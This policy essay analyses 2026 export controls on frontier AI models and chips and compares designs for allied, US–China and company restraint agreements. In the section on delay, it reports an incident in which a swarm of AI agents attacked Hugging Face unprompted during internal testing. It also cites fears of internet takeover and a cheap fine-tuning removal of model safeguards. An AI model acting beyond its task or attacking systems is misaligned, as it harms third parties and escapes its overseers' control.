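Home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. According to the official text, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for innovation and cyber security. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny.

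The first commitment covers obtaining models but not refusing them to anyone else. It has no deadline, no procedure and no promise that the United States would exempt its allies from another directive. The ministers who signed it don't run American export licensing, which is the Commerce Department's job. The discussion of risky characteristics comes closer to supplier restraint, because a control list would have to start from such characteristics, but the ministers didn't publish any.

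### European and Chinese reactions

RUSI warned in the summer that cutting off foreigners would encourage them to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Governments and companies had commercial reasons for such projects before the directive, so the directive alone doesn't explain them.

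By December, though, European leaders were openly citing the restrictions. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. She spoke at a Paris conference where eight companies, including Mistral AI and ASML, pledged to cooperate on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Levine and Smith warned that controls on arms exports could provoke the same response. Frontier models are so expensive that Europe may not develop one soon, but a successful European developer would be another supplier for any later agreement to include.

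In July, Chinese officials reportedly talked to the country's developers about restricting overseas access to their best models, and in October the government published draft export controls on the largest and highest-ranked ones. The two main supplier states were both moving towards licensing within a few months of each other. Neither had made its restraint depend on the other's, so either could abandon its controls without breaking a promise.

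### The November rule on remote use of chips

On 19 November the Commerce Department issued a rule extending American controls to foreign data centres that rent out computing power, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that day as the rule's planned effective date.

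The licence requirement applies when a chip supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a restricted company with capacity above the threshold. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its work between sites.

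The rule also covers chips that data centres have already installed. An operator serving restricted companies above the threshold has 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chip suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

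The rule also affects access to models, because it applies beyond the data centre's direct customer. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a Chinese retailer. The data centre would need a licence if the work exceeded the threshold, even though the start-up isn't Chinese. A Chinese developer serving its own model to many customers from a foreign data centre could face the same requirement. The United States can therefore limit some Chinese sales of API access, which it could not do by controlling American models.

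This was again one government acting alone. The department announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. The rule's legal authority is uncertain, for much the same reason as in June. The department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

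Washington backed the rule with threats against other countries. It now requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies that report on their chips are exempt. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says the department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

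### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November was the closest any group of governments came to a joint commitment. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, all members of Pax Silica.

The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. The signatories call protecting them "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their own national policies. They also resolve to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed is devoted to AI security.

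VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes the declaration as a promise to work together against theft and smuggling. The declaration's wording is a little weaker. It mentions "illicit transfer" in defining what needs protection, but no signatory promises to refuse a particular sale. A transfer is illicit only if it breaks a rule, so one signatory could still lawfully sell a model that another had withheld. The declaration has no control list, denial notices or no-undercut rule. Model weights would fit under "software" or "knowledge", but the declaration doesn't name them.

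The membership is a bigger weakness for an agreement about frontier models. Most signatories supply money, chips, energy or equipment, and nearly all the leading closed models come from American companies. China is outside the group, and VOA paraphrased its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". Most Pax Silica members had not signed either. The initiative had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, by its June summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean's paper also records criticism that the initiative is non-binding and leaves out Canada.

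Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the meeting, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). It is unclear whether they did. Dutch participation would matter most for chipmaking equipment.

The declaration changed little. Singapore, for example, signed it as a trusted partner on 15 November, and within days the new chip rule listed Singapore among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

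### The Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to develop shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026).

In Washington in September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and includes no commitment to withhold, delay or report transfers of models (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

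Trump seemed uninterested in going further. He told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch's comparison, which put the average gap at seven months, suggests that he was too optimistic. The estimate matters because a government that thinks its rival is far behind has little reason to offer concessions in exchange for that rival's restraint.

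Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would limit how each country uses AI, but not what it sells or publishes. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

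Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese statements that Rediff quotes mention transfers of models. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. Both would help suppliers that wanted to coordinate releases. But in mid-November, the incident channel announced two months earlier was still not working, and senior officials were relying on direct contact.

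## Designing a restraint agreement among frontier AI suppliers

Three kinds of agreement could turn the separate limits of 2025 and 2026 into joint ones. The United States could form a club with its allies, the United States and China could agree to hold back the most dangerous capabilities, or the companies could make a pact among themselves.

### Members, controlled items and terms

Belfield's detailed plan for an allied club includes an international agency to check each country's rules for frontier developers, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that passed could import the most advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies could also carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield accepts that building all this may take years or decades. A club that wanted to restrain the next few models would have to start with chip access, his main reward for joining,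 and leave the rest for later.

The United States and China would probably need to start with a narrower agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he sets out four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The ban looks the most promising, since neither government would gain if a terrorist group made such a weapon. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint.

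Companies could move faster than governments. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. An agreement to restrain transfers could be less demanding than a pause. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

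The table gives one plausible set of terms for each design.

| Term | Allied club | Washington–Beijing understanding | Company pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and allies with frontier developers, large data centres or chip-tool makers | The two governments, each responsible for its own companies | Developers with models near the frontier |
| Controlled item | Weights, and API access without safeguards, for models that fail an agreed test | Automated cyberattack and help with biological weapons | Any release of a model that fails an agreed test |
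| Conditions of access | Vetted defenders first; weights only at approved sites | Each government chooses its own defenders; no open release during the delay | Vetted defenders first, chosen by each company |
| Notice of refused customers | Denial notice within two days and a no-undercut rule | Warnings about capabilities, without customers' names | Signs of fraudulent accounts, sent through an auditor |
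| Detection | Inspections, cloud companies' records, shared intelligence | Tests of released models, national intelligence | Evaluators inside each company, test purchases |
| Penalty | Loss of easy access to advanced chips | The other side ends its own delay | Forfeited deposit |
| Compensation | Guaranteed access to members' models | Controlled access for defence, early software repairs | None between rivals |

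Suppliers in the agreement have to notify each other quickly because their lead may last only months. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 60-day limit for notices would use up much of that time. The United States and China would not exchange customers' names, since the names could reveal what their intelligence agencies know.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much enthusiasm for Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Chinese reaction is unsurprising, because Amodei also wants tighter chip controls to widen the American lead. The New Indian Express compares his plan with a mathematical model of a two-player race. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.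 The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. If that's right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more to help the two governments reach an understanding than further chip controls, although the controls might still lengthen the American lead.

### One release under three agreements

Suppose an American company finishes a model called Heron in January. In tests, Heron finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks by itself. The company expects a Chinese developer to publish an open-weight equivalent that August. A telecoms company in a country outside the club asks for full access to Heron, and Heron's developer refuses because the telecoms company won't say who would use it.

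Under the allied club, about 50 organisations can use Heron over the network in month one, including the members' cyber agencies and the companies that maintain operating systems, browsers and network equipment. Banks and hospitals join in month three, when there are repairs to install. Everyone else waits or uses a version that won't write attacks. The other members learn about the telecoms company within two days, so a British or Japanese supplier can't serve it without consulting Washington. But the company can download a weaker Chinese model immediately and an equal one in August. The limits lapse after six months unless every member agrees to renew them, and they end at once if an equal open-weight model appears. This uses the veto better than the older regimes do, because no single member can keep a restriction in place when the others want to end it.

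Under the Washington–Beijing understanding, each government chooses its own first users. In January, Washington tells Beijing that an American company has an automated attack capability and when the company plans to release it more widely. In return, the Chinese developer delays its open release from August to November. The telecoms company can't get the capability from either country, even though nobody has passed on its name. American allies do worse than they would under the club, because they depend on Washington's list and had no part in the bargain. The limits lapse in November, or earlier if a company in either country releases a model with this capability.

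The extra three months gained from the bargain with Beijing are more valuable when people install repairs slowly. If the share of exposed computers halves every two months, it falls from about 9 percent after seven months to 3 percent after ten. If it halves every four months, it falls from 30 percent to 18 over the same period.

Under the company pact, an auditor tells the other members that a model has failed the cyber test, and they hold back models of similar ability for 90 days. Heron's developer chooses its first users, and everyone else waits until April. When the telecoms company turns to an American rival, the auditor can pass on any evidence of fraud, but the rival decides whether to sell the company an existing model. The Chinese developer isn't a member and still publishes in August. The pact is the easiest of the three to start quickly, but it gives defenders the least time.

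A data centre that wants to hold Heron's weights should meet a much higher security standard than an ordinary user. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Resisting a capable state takes the upper end of level 4 or level 5. In 2024 he wrote that no AI company had reached level 3. A host of Heron should have to show at least level 4, and an outside team should try to break in before the weights arrive. If no host passes, allied users can still reach the model over the network.

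The developer's own site has to meet the same standard, because withholding a model makes it more attractive to thieves. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China couldn't try Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what the model could do. He said the companies building such models also hold thousands of newly found software flaws, which are worth stealing too. The club's inspectors or the pact's auditor could check a site. Washington and Beijing would each have to certify their own sites.

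### What a supplier gains by breaking the agreement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to "harden". A company can believe this and still be tempted to sell first, because the first customers of a much better model may stay for years. Suppose selling alone is therefore worth 20 points instead of the 10 in the earlier enrichment example, while joint restraint is still worth 6 and open competition 2. By the same formula, the discount factor needed for restraint is

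(20 − 6)/(20 − 2) = 14/18 ≈ 0.78,

or about 0.92 if the breach stays hidden for three rounds. In the enrichment example it was 0.50 and 0.79.

The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the agreement becomes pointless. Suppose a round lasts one generation of models, and a company gives the next round 95 percent of the weight of this one. If there is a 20 percent chance in each round that an outsider's open-weight model makes restraint useless, the company's effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which is slightly too low to sustain restraint even if rivals detect a breach immediately. If the chance is 10 percent, the factor rises to about 0.86, which is enough if rivals respond in the next round but not if the breach stays hidden for three rounds.

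Giving members chips would help the club. Suppose membership brings chips worth 4 points a round, which a cheating supplier keeps receiving until the others catch it. Joint restraint is then worth 10 and selling alone is worth 24, while the payoff after discovery stays at 2. The threshold falls to 14/22, or about 0.64, and to 0.86 if cheating stays hidden for three rounds. The company pact has no comparable reward unless a government provides one.

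Open release is harder to deter. The threat in the game is that the other suppliers will end their own restraint, but once one supplier has published a model's weights, the others have nothing left to withhold for that model. They could retaliate by releasing the next model freely, but that model would probably be more dangerous, so they have good reason to forgive the offender and return to restraint. If the offender expects forgiveness, its payoff after the breach is 6 instead of 2. The required discount factor becomes (20 − 6)/(20 − 6) = 1, which no supplier that prefers earlier gains can meet.

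The penalty therefore has to hurt the offender without putting more models into circulation. In this example, it would have to reduce the offender's payoff by at least 14 points, and by more if it were imposed later. Members could deposit money in advance and lose it if they published a restricted model. A developer that trails the leaders might also publish for reasons not included in the payoffs, such as taking paying customers from them. Governments can't easily make each other pay deposits, so Washington and Beijing would do better to require a licence before any open release that their understanding covers. China's draft controls could supply part of such a system.

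### What the members could check

Suppliers can check each other's public releases fairly well, because they can download or buy a rival's model and test it. They can also send test customers to see whether a rival sells what it has promised to withhold. A secret transfer of weights is much harder to find, because the supplier still has its own copy and an inspector can't discover the transfer by counting what is left.

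*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to help verify an international ban on certain AI research. Several would also suit a restraint agreement, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated review of a company's code and full-time auditors in its offices. Some of these have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, and the securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Toshiba case suggests that rewards would be worth the money, since CoCom learned of the sale from someone who knew about it through his work.

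Research is much harder to monitor than releases. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges at random to chips in the largest data centres. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

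Amodei's idea of a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors would be harder still to verify. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's. That could work among American companies, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators into its best laboratories.

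The evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they check. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Under a pact, the companies could pay the fees into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators.

An understanding between the United States and China should therefore cover what companies sell and publish, but not research. Neither government would let the other see whether its military or intelligence agencies were using a withheld model, so the text would still have to permit such use or include a promise that nobody could verify.

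### Whether delay is worth the dependence it creates

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. He points to a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

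But the incident is weak support for restraining transfers. The attack began during an internal test, before OpenAI had sold or given the models to anyone, so limits on customers wouldn't have prevented it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain their models. A restraint agreement would need a separate rule for internal testing. The incident better supports using Amodei's evaluators, who would be present during such tests.

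Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly about countries that depend on someone else's models. They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built their own system (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this despite decades of alliance with the United States, because a promise of access is never fully credible while the supplier can switch the service off.

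The comparison shows that guarantees alone won't reassure allies, but few allies could build an AI equivalent of Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. An ally shut out of American models is more likely to use Chinese ones, as CEPA and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* both warned after the June directive. In July, the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga* similarly argued that ad hoc American controls "could help China".

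Switching to a Chinese open-weight model doesn't fully replace what a refused buyer has lost, at least for cyber work. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 software flaws to exploit. It didn't gain full control of the program with any of them, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so with about 20 on average. But open-weight models are improving quickly, and a buyer that switches in protest may not come back. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models, so the Chinese supply isn't reliable either.

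The club could make its guarantee more credible by storing model weights in allied countries, where the US government couldn't switch them off overnight. But this would give thieves more places to attack, and an ally with its own copy could leave the club and keep using the model. Until hosts can meet the security standard, the club could promise not to cut off a member's existing access without, say, 30 days' notice. A president could still break that promise, but an agreed procedure would be better than what happened in June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice.

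Gomes (2026) argues more broadly against restriction in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to gain some control over AI. If suppliers restrict access and offer nothing in its place, users turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models running where nobody can monitor them. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The case shows that evasion happens, but not how much more computing power the buyers would have had without the controls.

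Gomes concedes that restriction works better when suppliers also provide a monitored and affordable alternative. Under all three designs, suppliers could offer refused customers a version of the model with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Gomes argues that safeguards on closed models are fragile too. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed them from an older OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. That is a good reason to restrict customers' ability to retrain a dangerous model, and a supplier can also close the account of a customer who tries.

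Gomes would prefer to put the safeguards in the chips, so that models could circulate widely while the hardware checked how people used them. This could eventually be less discriminatory than a club that chooses its customers. But he acknowledges that older chips without such features are a problem, and many would still be running when Heron came out. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. They are probably right over a period of several years, but an agreement that aims to give defenders seven months doesn't need to stop it.

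### When rivals agree whom to serve

Competition law usually forbids the kind of coordination that a pact between companies would require. US courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are normally illegal without any such weighing. A joint decision to hold back a model looks very much like an agreement to limit output. An agreement to refuse the same customers would also be legally risky.

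A company that delays a model on its own faces little antitrust risk, because a violation requires an agreement. The promises, notices, checks and penalties in a formal pact make it more likely to work, but they also give a court evidence of an agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's sales. Courts may also reject safety as a defense. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the law assumes competition is beneficial. A company that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

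Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of such cases may deter even plainly useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. The legal position was still unsettled in late 2026. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and some respondents asked them to protect work on AI safety. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

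There are good reasons not to let the leading companies write the terms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative expects costly rules to keep new companies out. Neither point shows that the danger is invented. A law requiring every developer to delay a model that failed a test would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. That favours the two designs in which governments impose the limits, though Felstead thought Congress unlikely to act soon.

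The European Commission once approved a similar arrangement for a sensitive nuclear technology. In October 1971 British Nuclear Fuels, the French Atomic Energy Commission and a German company, KEWA, agreed to reprocess one common type of reactor fuel only through a joint company, United Reprocessors. They would set prices together and share the work between the British and French plants, and KEWA would delay building a large plant until those two were full. The *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976) found that the agreement restricted competition in all these ways but exempted it.

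European law allowed an exemption if an agreement improved production or technical progress, gave customers a fair share of the benefit, contained only indispensable restrictions and didn't let the firms eliminate competition. The decision granted the exemption mainly because of cost. Reprocessing a kilogram in a plant that handled 1,500 tonnes a year cost less than half as much as in a 300-tonne plant, so national plants built too small or too early would have wasted public money. The firms had to report their prices, contracts and exchanges of know-how. The exemption would end when the three plants had run at an average of 75 percent of capacity for two years, or on 31 December 1986, whichever came first.

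United Reprocessors sold a service while its members kept the plants, much as an AI developer sells API access and keeps the weights. The European Commission exempted the arrangement from competition rules on efficiency grounds, and customers would still get their fuel reprocessed. Developers that agreed to withhold a model would instead have to persuade regulators that customers gain more from safer software than they lose by waiting. The Commission also took more than four years to decide, although it backdated the exemption to 1971. Since 2004, companies in Europe have generally had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, which is quicker but leaves them with the risk of being wrong.

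An exemption for AI companies could use the same double expiry date. Permission to coordinate over Heron would end after six months or when an equally capable open-weight model appeared, whichever came first. The companies would have to send regulators every notice they exchanged, and the exemption wouldn't let them coordinate prices or divide up customers.
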